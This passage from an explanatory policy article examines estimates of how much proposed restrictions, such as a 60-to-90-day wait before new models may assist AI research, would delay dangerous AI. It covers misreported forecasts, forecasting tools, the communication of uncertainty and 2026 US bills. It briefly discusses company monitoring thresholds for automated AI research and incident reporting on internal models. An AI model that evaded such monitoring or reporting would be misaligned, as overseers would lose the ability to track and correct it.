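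Mistakes also arise when reporters compare different statistics. In early 2026, articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and elsewhere reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. According to AI Futures Project, they compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with the output of a new model run at median parameters. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its mode comes well before its median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. The articles also presented the website's default result as his, although it used Lifland's parameters. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

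### Tools that let readers change the assumptions

Publishing the model as well as its result is one way to address these problems. The AI Futures Model's website lets visitors enter their own parameter values, and Lifland's post links to a policy explorer that shows an example trajectory with the waiting period in effect.

Lifland and colleagues also released a much simpler tool for forecasts based on coding uplift. Kokotajlo's starting values are a twofold speed-up today and a gain that doubles every five months. Changing one at a time shows how much each matters:

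| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AI speeds up coding 1.2-fold today, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| AI speeds up coding fourfold today, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |

Someone who trusts METR's measurement more than the staff survey, or the reverse, can see at once that the choice is worth 20 months.

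Tools that let users enter their own parameter values show parameter uncertainty well, but they show structural uncertainty badly because the equations stay the same whatever the user enters. Showing a single trajectory also makes a forecast look more certain than showing a distribution would. If the code is public, users can sometimes change more than these inputs. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the probability of *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve to about zero, before titotal's critique appeared, because the curve looked suspicious.

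### What the estimators want

Nearly everyone who estimates these delays also has a view on what should happen. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A finding that Anthropic's measures add days or weeks supports the project's case for stronger measures. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally.

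Anthropic has commercial interests. It had gone public 11 days before Amodei's essay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking an MSCI index had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. The postponement was presented as evidence of the company's commitment to safety five weeks after the October prospectus had listed it among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors.

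A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they do not show that the calculation is wrong. Lifland's assumptions about when the 60-to-90-day wait would start and what it would cover both lengthen the estimated delay, whereas someone trying to make Amodei's proposal look weak would choose assumptions that shorten it. Häggström also chose assumptions he considered generous to Anthropic. Anthropic has not published a competing estimate of how much later dangerous AI would arrive.

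### What research on communicating uncertainty suggests

Other fields have worked for decades on how to describe uncertainty to officials. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later found that his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo also called superhuman coders by 2027 a "serious possibility", but they included a probability of about 25–40%.

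The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies now define such terms numerically, though not in the same way:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

When Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027, an intelligence analyst could have taken that to mean a 60% chance, and a climate scientist a chance of at least 66%.

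Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the analysis. The IPCC bases confidence on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well it agrees. The US standard tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Estimates of delay need the same distinction. A model might give an 80% chance that a restriction adds at least three months, even though its builders have low confidence in its equations.

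Defining probability terms such as "very likely" does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probabilities that the terms conveyed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them. In a later study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that people understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside them in the text.

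In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), including one on the BBC News website, giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. A vague verbal warning that the number might be wrong reduced it more. Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less, but these results suggest they would lose little credibility by publishing an estimate such as "four months, with an 80% range of one to ten" (an invented example).

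The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, is more qualitative. It describes where experts agree, where they disagree and where evidence is missing, and it mostly sets out possible paths for AI without assigning probabilities to them. That avoids false precision, but officials need numbers to choose between a 60-day and a 90-day wait.

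### A statement that officials could use

The White House presented Iran's breakout time as at least one year and left out an assumption that could have cut it to seven or eight months. A more useful statement would include the conditions on which the number depends. Using Lifland's projection, it might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Restriction | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may assist capabilities research, from January 2027 |
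| Milestone | TED-AI |
| Baseline | Companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |
| Delay | A median of 3.5 to 5 months |
| Range | The 10th and 90th percentiles of the delay, and the results of at least one model with different equations |
| Main assumptions | The rule covers every improvement, companies comply, and research continues on older models |
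| What would change the estimate | A new measurement of how much AI speeds up research, or an exemption for small improvements |

Lifland's post supplies most of this. The main gap is the range, for which he gives no percentiles.

Officials also need to know whether the range crosses a point at which they would act differently. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration covers all causes, so the best estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7, is just below that threshold, but the true value could be well above it. Reporting only the 1.7 would make the company look safely below the threshold.

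### The 2026 bills in Congress

Several US bills would create a need for such estimates or supply data for them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, depends most directly on estimates of delay because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To choose a limit, officials would need to know how fast capabilities would grow without it and how much later a dangerous one would arrive with it. They would also need an agreed measure of capability, but the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. He still preferred "pacing" to a pause.

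Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so on their forecast the limits could come too late in about half of cases. The median delay could then be zero, even if the limits added years in the other half. Forecasters who expect TED-AI in the 2030s would calculate a much longer delay from the same draft.

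Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Because the developer could keep improving the model internally, the relevant estimate is how much longer outsiders and rivals would wait for access. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could apply most of it without estimating any delay.

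The FRONTIER Act would give government forecasters better data. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the version introduced in July would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

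Fist and colleagues, who work at or with IFP, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They still want governments to prepare for it by defining thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. They also want companies to publish more about how AI progress works and how much research they have automated, so that outsiders can model the effects. But they would require disclosure only of information about managing risks. Companies would still decide how much to reveal about the pace of their research, which estimates of delay depend on most.
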